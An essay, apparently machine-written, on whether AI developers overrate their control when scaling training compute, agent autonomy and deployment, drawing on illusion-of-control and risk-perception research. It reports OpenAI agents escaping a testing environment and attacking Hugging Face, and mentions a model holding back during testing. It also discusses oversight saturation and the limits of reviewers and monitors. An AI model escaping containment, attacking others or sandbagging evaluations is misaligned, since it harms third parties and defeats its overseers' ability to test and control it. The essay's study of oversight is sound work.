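# Perceived controllability and risk acceptance in decisions to scale AI autonomy

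## What it means to see AI scaling as under one's own control

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve and spread their systems by scaling, which means training models with more computing power, letting them do more without asking for approval, and putting them in front of more people. Each of these steps is the developer's own choice and carries some risk, from security breaches to the loss of human control over AI. Psychologists use the term *illusion of control* for a person's belief that they influence an outcome more than they do. The question is whether AI developers have this illusion when they decide to scale, and whether it leads them to give possible harms less weight than the available evidence warrants.

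What one should do about scaling depends partly on whether developers misjudge its risk. A better forecast might change the decision of a developer who does, but it has no error to correct if the developer judges the risk correctly and scales anyway, for example because a rival will. Very few studies have tested AI developers directly, so most of the evidence comes from other people making other kinds of decisions.

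### The three levers

Call a quantity that the developer sets directly a lever. Three of them matter here.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A developer chooses to increase it when it reserves enough chips to train its next model with ten times the calculation of the last one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes progress in machine intelligence mainly to growing computing power and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

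Autonomy is how much an AI system may do without a person approving each step. Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, are the clearest example. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the usual safeguard is an approval gate, which is software that sorts the agent's proposed actions and holds the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. If a company changes the gate so that the agent may delete files without approval, it has raised the agent's autonomy.

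Deployment breadth is how many users a system has, how many copies of it run, and how many settings it is used in. ChatGPT had 100 million regular users two months after its launch. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) cite this figure in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* to argue that any harm in such a product reaches large numbers of people as fast as the product does.

The effects of these levers also multiply. Ten times as many copies of an agent, each taking ten times as many steps between approvals, take a hundred times as many unapproved steps.

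### A setting and what follows from it

A developer can fix the compute for a training run almost exactly, but not the model that results. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments, says that the results sometimes surprise the company, and describes AI as "grown more than designed". Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, uses the same image in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and says that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours in AI than in ordinary software. Control over autonomy is similarly limited, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions and nobody can list all their possible action sequences beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that testing enough of these sequences is too expensive for most deployers. A company can also choose how broadly to deploy a product, but opening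 it to the public means that the company does not decide what 100 million people will ask of it.

In psychology, *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) distinguishes objective from subjective control, and the agents, means and ends of control from one another. Here the developer is the agent, scaling is the means, and the end is a useful system that does no serious harm. The developer has firm control over scaling, but it is doubtful how reliably scaling leads to that end.

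*Actual control* is how much a person's actions change the chance or size of an outcome. One measure of it is *contingency*, the chance of the outcome when the person acts minus its chance when they do not. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, the contingency is minus two percentage points. *Perceived control* is how much the person believes their actions matter. A manager who thinks the same safeguard cuts the chance to 1 per cent perceives nine points of control but has only two. The illusion of control is the amount by which perceived control exceeds actual control. A strong sense of control is not necessarily an error, since some people do have a lot of control.

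*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which being in control means being able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them reliably. Winning the lottery doesn't qualify, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating, and neither does wanting the sun to rise, because it will rise anyway. The standard is useful for AI because developers can have a run of launches without a disaster through luck, or because the system was never going to do harm at that scale. They controlled the result only if good safeguards prevented a disaster.

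Developers still have real control over scaling. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's statement that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI did pause some training after its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. This shows that the developer can slow scaling, and the pause presumably prevented some further trouble, but it came too late to prevent the attack.

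People who control how far an AI system is scaled might feel that they also control the consequences. The review article *Illusions of Control* describes one psychological explanation, which is that people estimate their control with a shortcut, based on whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and what they did. Scaling seems to supply both cues, since the developer means to get a more capable model, adds compute, and gets one. The article adds that illusions of control are especially likely when people are personally involved, know the task well, know in advance which outcome they want, and concentrate on success. These conditions sound much like those at an AI company before a launch, but the resemblance is only a reason to look for the illusion there.

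### A worked example: review that does not grow

A small calculation gives a feel for the gap. Its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company's agents take N actions a day and a share p of these are harmful. Reviewers can check R actions a day. They pick them at random and stop every harmful action they check. When N exceeds R, N − R actions go through unchecked, and the expected number of harmful actions that escape is

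escapes = p(N − R).

Suppose a fraction p = 1 in 10,000 of the agents' actions are harmful and reviewers can check R = 50,000 actions a day. At N = 100,000 actions a day, the agents take 10 harmful ones, the reviewers check half of all actions, and 5 harmful actions escape review. If the company raises N to 1,000,000 without expanding the review team, the agents take 100 harmful actions and the reviewers check only one action in twenty. Then 95 harmful actions escape review, 19 times as many as before, although activity has grown only tenfold.

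Someone used to review catching half of the harmful actions may assume that it still does, and so expect 50 escapes a day. They know N exactly because they set it, but they overestimate their influence on the outcome, since review now stops only a twentieth of harmful actions. Their figure of 50 would be correct if the company had also raised R to 500,000. To keep escapes at 5 a day, the company would need 950,000 checks a day, or agents with only 1 harmful action in 190,000.

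The mistake is easy for the people involved to miss, because reviewers find p × R harmful actions a day, which is 5 both before and after the expansion. They also do the same amount of work and file the same number of reports. They have the information for a correct estimate, but someone has to multiply the rate of 1 harmful action per 10,000 checked by the million actions taken to get 100. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and warns that it can set in silently, long before any particular failure.

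Real review may stop more or fewer harmful actions than the model predicts. A filter that steers reviewers towards suspicious actions would do better than random picks, but reviewers do not stop every harmful action they look at. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers on 125 hand-labelled agent actions (a score of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Reviewers also tire, and the same paper reports that safety was highest when the system sent them only some of the actions.

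N also does not have to outpace R. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) examines fields such as patent examination and court filings, where anyone can submit material and AI lets them submit more. Hiring reviewers adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound, and failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. A hospital with a fixed medical staff avoids this problem in diagnosis because it controls its own caseload. A developer that runs agents internally looks more like the hospital, because it could limit N to what its reviewers can manage. Once it sells the agents to the public, N also depends on the customers.

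The calculation doesn't show whether anybody makes this mistake, or why they would. Expecting 50 counts as an illusion of control by definition, but it could come from careless arithmetic rather than from feeling in control. One test would be to give the same figures to an outsider with no part in the decision. If the outsider also answers 50, feeling in control is not the cause.

### The hypothesis as a chain

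The suspicion about AI developers comes to three claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Developers overrate their control over what follows from scaling.
2. Overrating their control makes the risk look smaller to them.
3. Because the risk looks smaller, they scale further than they otherwise would.

In the example, a manager believes that review still stops half of all harmful actions, so expects 50 escapes rather than 95, and therefore approves an expansion they would have rejected at 95. All three steps have to hold. If each had a 70 per cent probability and the three were independent, the probability of all three holding would be about 34 per cent.

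To show that developers overrate their control, one must measure both the control they have and the control they think they have. Actual control is hard to measure. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, a study of volunteers with and without mild depression, points out that an experimenter must know the actual control and be able to adjust it, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, researchers calculate the contingency by comparing how often the outcome occurs after an action with how often it occurs without one. Nobody can run a frontier AI company through a few hundred such trials. The nearest substitute is probably to write down, before a launch, a forecast of how many harmful actions the safeguards will stop, and then compare it with the count. One wrong forecast would mean little, but repeatedly optimistic forecasts would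 be strong evidence that developers overrate their control, provided the forecasters were wrong about their safeguards. If they only underestimated p, they misjudged the agents and not their own influence.

In practice the two errors can occur together, with a mistake about the system leading to a mistake about its safeguards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method in which a controller acts on a mental model of the thing it controls. One failure it lists is a controller who underestimates what an AI system can do, perhaps because the system held back during testing, and so uses safeguards suited to a weaker system.

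To test whether overestimating their control makes people see less risk, an experiment would need to change how much control they feel they have, keep the real odds the same, and ask them to estimate the danger. The claim about scaling would need evidence that scaling decisions change with perceived risk when competition and pay are held constant.

Research on entrepreneurship has tested a similar chain, from perceived control to lower perceived risk to the decision to go ahead. In *Cognitive biases, risk perception and venture formation*, Simon and colleagues (2000) gave 191 business students a case about starting a company and asked how risky the venture looked and whether they would start it. Students with a stronger illusion of control tended to see less risk. Simon and colleagues tentatively concluded that people start ventures because they do not perceive the risks, rather than because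 they knowingly accept them. That is close to the hypothesis about AI developers, but these were students deciding on paper, and a survey of this sort cannot establish that the belief in control came first. Someone already keen on the venture might talk themselves into believing that they could control it and that the risk was low.

### Critch's early version of the argument

In a 2018 draft, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the illusion of control, a bias towards seeing control where there is none, to AI developers. The draft was about "prepotent" AI, which Critch defined as AI that humanity collectively cannot stop from transforming the world once someone has deployed it, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Critch asked how a team could deploy such a system without recognising it as prepotent. The most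 obvious explanation was the lack of a mature science for assessing it. Developers would then have to interpret their test results by intuition, which has known biases. Critch listed the illusion of control first among them because prepotence is by definition a loss of human control.

Critch listed it again as a reason why a team that recognised the system's power might still overrate the system's good intentions. The same list included optimism bias (believing that bad events are less likely to happen to oneself than to comparable others) and the tendency to stay committed to a failing project. A developer might, for instance, think its own system safer than everyone else's.

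*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) does not include the passage. A prospective co-author had asked for it to be removed, worried that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science, and then decided not to join the paper. Critch published the passage separately some years later, after public concern about extinction from AI had become more respectable.

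Many bias experiments had failed to replicate by 2018, so Critch chose effects that had held up. For the illusion of control, the draft relied on the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1975 definition and a later meta-analysis of 53 experiments. None of this evidence concerned AI developers. The argument applies findings about people in general to one unusual group, and it depends on the premise that developers have little except intuition to go on. That premise is weaker now that every frontier lab has a team studying what its own models are doing, but it still has some support. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models will generalise to new situations, and that it can rely less and less on reading the models' written reasoning, its main tool for monitoring them.

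In a related inference, Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that developers, users and policymakers may overestimate their control in dealing with AI systems and so put safeguards in place too late. They draw on *restraint bias*, people's tendency to overrate their own self-control. In the experiment behind it, smokers with inflated beliefs about their self-control exposed themselves to more temptation and smoked more. Self-control differs from control over a technology, but Roy-Stang and Davies propose studies to find out whether the biases they discuss apply to AI decisions. Critch's argument needs roughly the same testing.

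### Three rival explanations

Developers could also scale exactly as they do without any illusion.

- **Competition.** Developers see the risk correctly but expect a rival to take the step if they hold back; it would favour this explanation if they slowed down once their rivals verifiably did, with their risk estimates unchanged.
- **Incentives.** The people who decide collect much of the gain while others bear most of the harm; it would favour this explanation if decisions shifted with liability or pay while risk estimates stayed where they were.
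- **Informed acceptance.** Developers estimate the risk about right and think the benefits worth it; it would favour this explanation if their private forecasts proved accurate and an independent check of their safeguards left their decisions as they were.

There is some support for all three. Pachocki says that OpenAI sought far more compute than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He also says that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. The first reason sounds like competition and the second like a risk accepted for a reason. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, in a business that has become enormously lucrative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,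 puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

People who acknowledge serious risk can still overestimate their control. A stated risk of 10 per cent is too low if the evidence warrants 30, and a person can be pessimistic about the industry while trusting their own company's safeguards too much. Feeling unable to stop may also contribute to the overestimate, because it gives people a motive to believe that things are under control. In that case, a survey would find that many developers overestimate their control, but correcting the error would not slow anyone down.

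## Laboratory experiments on whether people overestimate their control

Psychologists usually test for the illusion of control by giving people a task they cannot influence, such as a lottery, and checking whether they act as if they could. The experimenter knows that participants have no control, whereas it is hard to know how much control AI developers have. But such tasks reveal little about people who, like developers, have some control.

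### Langer's lottery

Langer (1975) reported six experiments in *The Illusion of Control*, of which the second became the most famous. Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and 26 took the card the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked them what price they would sell their ticket back for. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and people who had not asked for $1.96. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so choosing one did not improve a person's odds.

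Langer thought people overestimate their control because they confuse chance with skill. In a game of skill, it helps to choose well, get involved, know the materials and have a weak opponent. Langer argued that when a game of chance has the same features, people approach it as if skill mattered, and so tested four cues: choice, involvement, familiarity and competition. *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) describes the competition experiment, in which 36 men bet up to 25 cents a round on drawing a higher card than their opponent. They bet more against a shy man with a twitch and a too-small jacket than against a confident, well-dressed one. In another experiment, people whose tickets carried ordinary letters were less willing than those whose tickets carried unfamiliar symbols to swap for a ticket with better odds.

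In the involvement experiment, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a different lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. In the first group, 64 per cent kept their old ticket, compared with 32 per cent in the second. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, point out that the people who refused gave up a better chance of winning.

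Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify, which a resale price does not measure directly. Someone who picked a favourite player may want $8.67 for the card without thinking it will win. People may also refuse to sell because they imagine how they would feel if the ticket they picked won for somebody else. Clark and Wohl find some support for several of these explanations and note that more than one could apply.

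### How large the effect is

Presson and Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis, which Critch's draft relied on, found smaller effects when experimenters asked people directly how much control they had than when they inferred it from something else, such as confidence. Langer's experiments never asked the direct question. A 1979 experiment measured both confidence and perceived control in students who tried to make a die land on a chosen colour by concentrating on it. The conditions meant to induce an illusion raised the students' confidence more than their rating of their own control. The hypothesis about AI developers concerns how much control people think they have, so a bold bet or a high price is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

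In a later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, Stefan and David (2013) estimated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which most psychologists would call moderate to large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person exposed to a cue such as choice or involvement scores higher than about 73 per cent of people who were not.

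But a difference between two groups doesn't show that either group is wrong. Presson makes this point about a 1975 study by Langer and Roth, in which students guessed the results of 30 coin tosses. The experimenters rigged the feedback so that everyone appeared to get 15 right, with the correct guesses coming mostly early, mostly late, or evenly spread. The students then estimated how many of the next 100 tosses they would guess correctly. The early winners said 54 on average, the late winners 49, and the evenly spread group 51. The right answer is 50. When Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the experiment in 1980, the early winners' estimate did not differ significantly from 50, while the late winners' estimate was significantly below it. At least part of the gap therefore came from late winners who were too pessimistic.

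Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the coin-toss study online with 289 people. Everyone made exactly 15 correct guesses, but early winners remembered about 1.5 more than late winners did and expected to get 5.7 more right in the next 100. On a combined score of five questions, the two groups differed by 0.40 standard deviations. Stefan and David had estimated 0.89 for this kind of experiment, from four studies with 312 people. The effect seems to be real but less than half as large as the older studies suggested, and the overall figure of 0.62 may also be too high.

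An AI company whose first few launches went well has started much like the early winners in the coin-toss experiment. But unlike a record of coin tosses, a good safety record contains some information about skill, so the company would be right to gain some confidence from it. The experiment cannot show how much confidence would be too much.

### Buttons and lights

Another line of research asks people to judge contingency itself. In symbols,

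contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

In Presson's experiment, 91 students completed 40 trials with a telegraph key and a blue light. On each trial they had two seconds to press the key or leave it alone, and at the end they rated the relation between the key and the light from 0 (none) to 100 (perfect). The light had a 75 per cent chance of coming on whether or not they pressed the key, so the contingency between pressing and the light was zero.

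People often report control over outcomes they cannot influence. In experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, students who were not depressed overestimated their control over a light that they could not influence when it came on frequently. The high frequency probably matters because people often press the button and then see the light come on. Each time looks like a success unless they compare it with the trials on which they did not press.

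Helena Matute found in 1996 that people who are trying to obtain an outcome rarely compare what happens when they act with what happens when they don't, because they act at almost every opportunity. People asked to find out how much they controlled the outcome acted less often and were better at noticing that they had no control. Clark and Wohl likewise mention that instructions to think analytically reduce the illusion. Pressing at every opportunity is sensible for people who want a result, if pressing has no penalty and might work, but it is a bad way to find out whether pressing works.

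The more often people press, the less they learn about what happens when they do not. A person who presses on 20 of the 40 trials can expect 15 lights after pressing and 15 after not pressing, so it is fairly easy to see that the key does nothing. A person who presses on 36 trials can expect 27 lights after pressing and 3 without. The contingency is zero in both cases, but the second person has only four trials without a press. About one time in four, the light will come on in no more than two of them, and the key will then seem to raise the chance of a light by about 25 points. A person who presses every time cannot calculate the contingency, because there are no trials without a press for comparison.

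Having few trials without a press makes an estimate noisy but doesn't bias it towards control, since the light might come on in all four of those trials and make pressing look harmful. The bias requires something more, such as judging control by the number of times a press and the light coincided, which is 27 for the constant presser and 15 for the other. Consistent with this, Presson found that students who pressed more often overestimated the contingency more, with a correlation of 0.32, even though the instructions had told them to press on some trials and not on others. This correlation leaves most of the differences between students unexplained, and students who already believed the key controlled the light may have pressed it more.

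Presson also gave the same students a coin-guessing task and a die-throwing task. Their errors on the key-and-light task were almost unrelated to their answers about coins and dice (correlations between 0.04 and 0.08), though the answers about coins and dice were somewhat correlated with each other (between 0.21 and 0.40). Presson concluded that "illusion of control" covers at least two different kinds of misjudgement. Someone who doesn't believe in lucky numbers might still misjudge what a button or a safeguard does. The key-and-light task is therefore the closer model of an AI developer's problem, and researchers have since given a similar task to traders at investment banks.

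### Failures to replicate the effect of choice

In 1995 Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber published four failed attempts to reproduce the difference in ticket prices from the lottery experiment. A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes their suspicion that the two positive reports then in print reflected "a sea of unreported failures to replicate". They also allowed that the effect might exist but be "highly volatile" and depend on some unknown combination of circumstances.

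One of those two positive reports came from Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), who replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*. They conceded that nobody had published an exact replication of Langer's experiment and that the effect was harder to produce than people had assumed. But they thought unpublished successes were just as likely as unpublished failures, and suggested that Austrians might respond differently from Americans. They also pointed to a 1975 experiment by Wortman, in which people who drew a marble from a can without looking felt more able to influence its colour than people for whom the experimenter drew it.

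In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) initially expected the effect to be robust. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, specifying their methods and analyses in advance. In the first nine, choosing made no detectable difference. In one of these, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. Those who chose their number and those who received one at random both bet 21 cents on average. People also did not expect to enjoy a chocolate more when they chose it themselves from several that looked identical.

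Klusowski and colleagues checked whether bets were sensitive enough to pick up a change in belief by adding a version in which choosing improved the chance of winning. Choosers bet more than non-choosers only in that version. When all six numbers had a 35 per cent chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, so that choosers could pick the best number, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

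A difference did finally appear when they hid a prize in one of several boxes and asked for probabilities. With three boxes, people who had picked their own box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, and people with an assigned box said 32.1 per cent. This looks like Langer's effect, but Klusowski and colleagues had another explanation. Suppose that one person in five believes from the start that the middle box is lucky and has a 60 per cent chance, with 20 per cent for each of the others, while everybody else says one third. If people choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is

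0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 60 = 38.7 per cent.

If the experimenter assigns boxes at random, participants who favour the middle box get it only a third of the time, and average confidence is 33.3 per cent. Participants who choose their own box seem over five percentage points more confident, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs.

To separate the two explanations, researchers in the last two experiments asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. A third of these people in one experiment, and 26 per cent in the other, already gave the boxes unequal chances, even though they had read that the chances were equal. If choosing created an illusion, the estimate for a person's most favoured box should have been higher after choosing. It was slightly lower, at 38.4 per cent after choosing compared with 39.9 before in one experiment, and 37.3 compared with 38.0 in the other.

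Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who had chosen a box, 22.0 per cent gave the three boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2 per cent of those with an assigned box and 20.7 per cent of those who answered beforehand. They calculated that the comparison between chosen and assigned boxes favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by 50 to 1. People who believed in fate or horoscopes were much more likely to give unequal chances, as were gamblers with more symptoms of a gambling problem. Some people clearly hold illusory beliefs about chance, but choosing does not seem to produce them.

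Clark and Wohl reply that few people hold the claim this refutes. They say lottery players choose family birthdays because they already think these numbers are special, and that choice is only one of several things that can strengthen a belief that more than chance is involved. That seems a fair description of lottery players, but in adopting it Clark and Wohl give up most of what made the original experiment interesting, which was that choosing by itself seemed to change what people expected.

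There is also some evidence that people do overestimate their control. In *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, Sloof and von Siemens (2017) let people pay to keep the right to decide between two tasks, even though this right was plainly useless. People who thought that deciding themselves would improve their chance of getting the task they preferred paid more for the right. So some people have an illusion of control when real money is at stake, and it affects what they do. Klusowski's explanation might still apply, because someone with a hunch about which option is better would rather decide than leave the choice to another person.

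These failures undermine one version of the effect, in which choosing among identical options makes people think they are more likely to win. Neither Klusowski's team nor Monson's tested competition, familiarity or prolonged involvement, and Monson's team notes that its task lasted only one round and gave participants very little to do. The early-wins effect did replicate, but it was smaller. The errors with buttons and lights do not depend on choosing among identical options. Without the choice effect, one cannot argue that AI developers overrate a safeguard simply because they picked it.

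Prior beliefs could also explain differences found in studies of developers. If the team that selected a safeguard rates it more highly than outsiders do, they may have selected it because they already rated it highly, in which case being in charge would not explain the difference. To find out, researchers would have to ask the team to rate the safeguard both before and after the decision.

### People who have some control

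When people have no control over an outcome, as with lotteries, coin tosses and the 75/75 light, they can only err by overestimating their control. Suppose that everyone's sense of their control is off by 10 points, half too high and half too low. The first half report 10. The second half would report −10, but the scale stops at 0, so they report 0. The average is 5, so the group seems to have an illusion of control even though its errors were balanced.

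Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, varied how much control people had and found in three studies that people with a great deal of control underestimate it. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which people tried to change the colour of a screen by clicking a mouse. They overestimated their control when clicks worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it when clicks worked 85 per cent of the time, and were about right when clicks always worked.

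Noisy judgement could produce this pattern without any wish to feel in control. A person who has seen only a few unclear results does well to lean partly on what they would have expected beforehand. Let C be actual control, m the control they expected to have, and w the weight that they put on what they observe, between 0 and 1. Their average judgement is then

J = wC + (1 − w)m.

If m is 50 per cent and w is 0.7, a person with 15 per cent control will report 25.5 per cent, and a person with 85 per cent control will report 74.5 per cent. The first overestimates by 10.5 points and the second underestimates by the same amount, though both follow the same reasonable rule. When every click works, there is little noise, so w should be close to 1 and the judgement should be close to correct, as was observed.

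By definition, the person who reports 25.5 has an illusion of control, but the two accounts explain it differently. On Langer's account people mistake the kind of situation they are in, while on this account they lack good information about it. More observations would help with the second problem but might not help with the first. Steiner (2018) goes further with a mathematical model of people who can't avoid misperceiving things but have some influence over which errors they make. They lose least when their errors are systematic, and an illusion of control is one such error. A person could therefore overrate their control and still decide about as well as their perception allows.

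The data in the 2011 paper may be unreliable. Researchers have since accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the sources of the data in their joint papers, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that Moore never had access to the raw data. Moore also reports a direct replication of the second study, which largely reproduced the original results, so one of the three studies has support that doesn't depend on Gino's files. The argument about zero control follows from the scale and doesn't depend on the data.

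### What this implies for a developer with partial control

A developer's safeguards have some effect, unlike participants' actions in Langer's lottery and the 75/75 task. Whether the developer overrates them should depend on how well they work, what it expected of them and how clear its feedback is. At the invented company, for example, reviewers stop only 5 of 100 harmful actions a day, so 95 escape. The table uses the formula above to calculate what share a manager would think the reviewers stop and how many escapes the manager would therefore expect.

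| Share the manager expected reviewers to stop (m) | Weight on evidence (w) | Share the manager thinks they stop | Escapes expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 18.5% | 81.5 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 30.5% | 69.5 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 45.5% | 54.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 81.5% | 18.5 |

Managers overestimate their control only modestly when feedback is decent, but the error becomes serious when feedback is poor and they started out optimistic. Both conditions seem plausible for AI. People from ordinary software are used to a high degree of control over what their product does, and may expect the same of AI systems, whose behaviour they are much less able to design. Feedback is good for common, visible failures and poor for rare or hidden ones, so the same manager might correctly judge their control over a spam filter but greatly overestimate their control over sabotage by an AI system.

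The formula also predicts that people will underestimate their control when it is strong. A developer has almost complete control over whether its next training run goes ahead. If it underrates this control, as people did with the mouse, it may feel more trapped by competition than it is. This is speculative, because the executives who say they cannot safely slow down alone are mostly talking about the race, over which each of them may really have little control.

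Presson reviews two other findings that bear on developers. Dunn and Wilson found in 1990 that people were less prone to the illusion of control when the stakes were higher, apparently because they thought harder about the odds. This is reassuring, although the stakes were a few dollars at most. Gollwitzer and Kinney found in 1989 that people still deciding whether to pursue a goal were less prone to the illusion than people who had settled on the goal and were working out how to reach it. A company in the last weeks before a launch is more like the second group, so it may be more prone to the illusion.

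Matute's finding may be the most useful one here, because developers have good reason to act all the time. A company that runs a safety filter on all its traffic never sees a week without the filter. If 99 weeks in 100 pass without a serious incident whether the filter is on or off, the company is in a 99/99 version of the light task, and will see one quiet week after another with the filter on. Switching the filter off now and then would be reckless if it works, and the company would learn little from it anyway. If the filter halved the weekly chance of an incident from 2 per cent to 1, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 2,300 weeks with the filter and as many without, or more than 40 years of each. The company can instead send the same harmful requests through a sealed test system with the filter on and then off, and count how many succeed in each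 case. This supplies the missing term in the formula, the rate without the filter, but only for the requests that somebody thought to test.

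## Experiments on whether a sense of control makes people accept more risk

Overrating their control would matter only if it made AI developers see less danger and scale AI autonomy further as a result. Few experiments have changed people's sense of control and measured both how risky they then thought a choice was and what they chose. Much of the research only compares hazards or people that already differ in control.

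### Voluntary risks and dreaded ones

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from various activities with their benefits, and concluded that the public accepts risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply. His conclusion assumes that a society has roughly the level of risk it wants. But people ski for fun, so voluntary activities differ from involuntary ones in more than control. Death rates also can't show whether skiers think skiing is safe or know the danger and ski anyway.

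In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and how many people it could kill at once. Two dimensions, which they called dread risk and unknown risk, accounted for most of the differences between hazards. In Slovic's later studies, lack of control was part of dread risk, along with catastrophic and fatal consequences.

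Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. They asked how far a person exposed to each hazard could avoid death or serious injury through skill or care, from 1 (uncontrollable) to 7 (controllable). Nuclear power scored 2.2 on average, commercial flying 2.7, motorcycles 4.9 and swimming 5.6. The less controllable a hazard seemed, the more people dreaded it, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 30 hazards.

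People can dread a hazard without thinking it likely to kill. Thirty-three of the participants also rated each hazard's risk of death, and the published averages imply a correlation of about −0.16 between perceived control and perceived risk, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 30 hazards. Handguns and smoking both scored about 5 for control, yet people rated handguns the riskiest hazard and smoking joint third. Perceived risk also predicted poorly what people would accept. They thought the current danger from handguns was about right, and that commercial flying would still be acceptable if it were somewhat riskier, although passengers can do almost nothing to prevent a crash.

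So control seems to affect how people feel about a hazard more than how deadly they think it is. In disputes about AI, the public may dread the technology more than developers do, even if both would estimate the same level of danger, because developers choose to take the risk and can adjust it, while the public can do neither.

### Optimism about one's own chances

In a 1980 study of optimism bias, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought bad events were less likely to happen to them, especially events they considered controllable. In a 1993 study by Frank McKenna, people thought they were less likely than average to have a car accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers. McKenna concluded that they were overestimating their control rather than being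 optimistic about everything.

Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and found that greater perceived control went with greater optimistic bias. An earlier version of their analysis, with 21 studies, found a correlation of 0.49, which would mean that perceived control accounts for about a quarter of the variance in optimistic bias. The relation varied with people's nationality, student status and level of risk, and with how researchers measured optimistic bias.

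Perceived control can correlate more weakly with people's estimates of their own risk than with optimism bias, which compares their risk with other people's. A decision depends more on how large one's own risk looks. In 1994 van der Velde, van der Pligt and Hooykaas asked three groups, 881 people in all, about their chance of catching HIV through sex. People who felt more in control gave lower estimates of their own risk, but the correlations were only between −0.14 and −0.28. Some of these people were presumably right, because someone who always uses a condom has more control over the risk and also a lower risk.

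*Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports a survey of about 8,700 people during the pandemic. They judged that they had much more control over whether they caught COVID-19 than over how ill it would make them. They were also more optimistic about avoiding infection (0.80 standard deviations above neutral) than about how severe the illness would be (0.35). Control was probably not the main reason for this difference in optimism, because people who saw a larger difference in control showed only a slightly larger difference in optimism. Differences in control accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation.

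Perceived risk can also change perceived control. *How Does COVID-19 Risk Perception Affect Sense of Control?* describes an experiment in which researchers made the pandemic seem more dangerous to some of 180 participants than to others. Those who saw more danger felt less in control, by 0.43 standard deviations. Similarly, the business students who saw little risk in a new venture could have felt able to control it because it seemed safe. An AI developer might also come to feel in control because its models have caused no trouble so far.

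### Drivers and passengers

Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers a video simulation of traffic. To vary the drivers' sense of control, the researchers told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control made this group comfortable with more risk.

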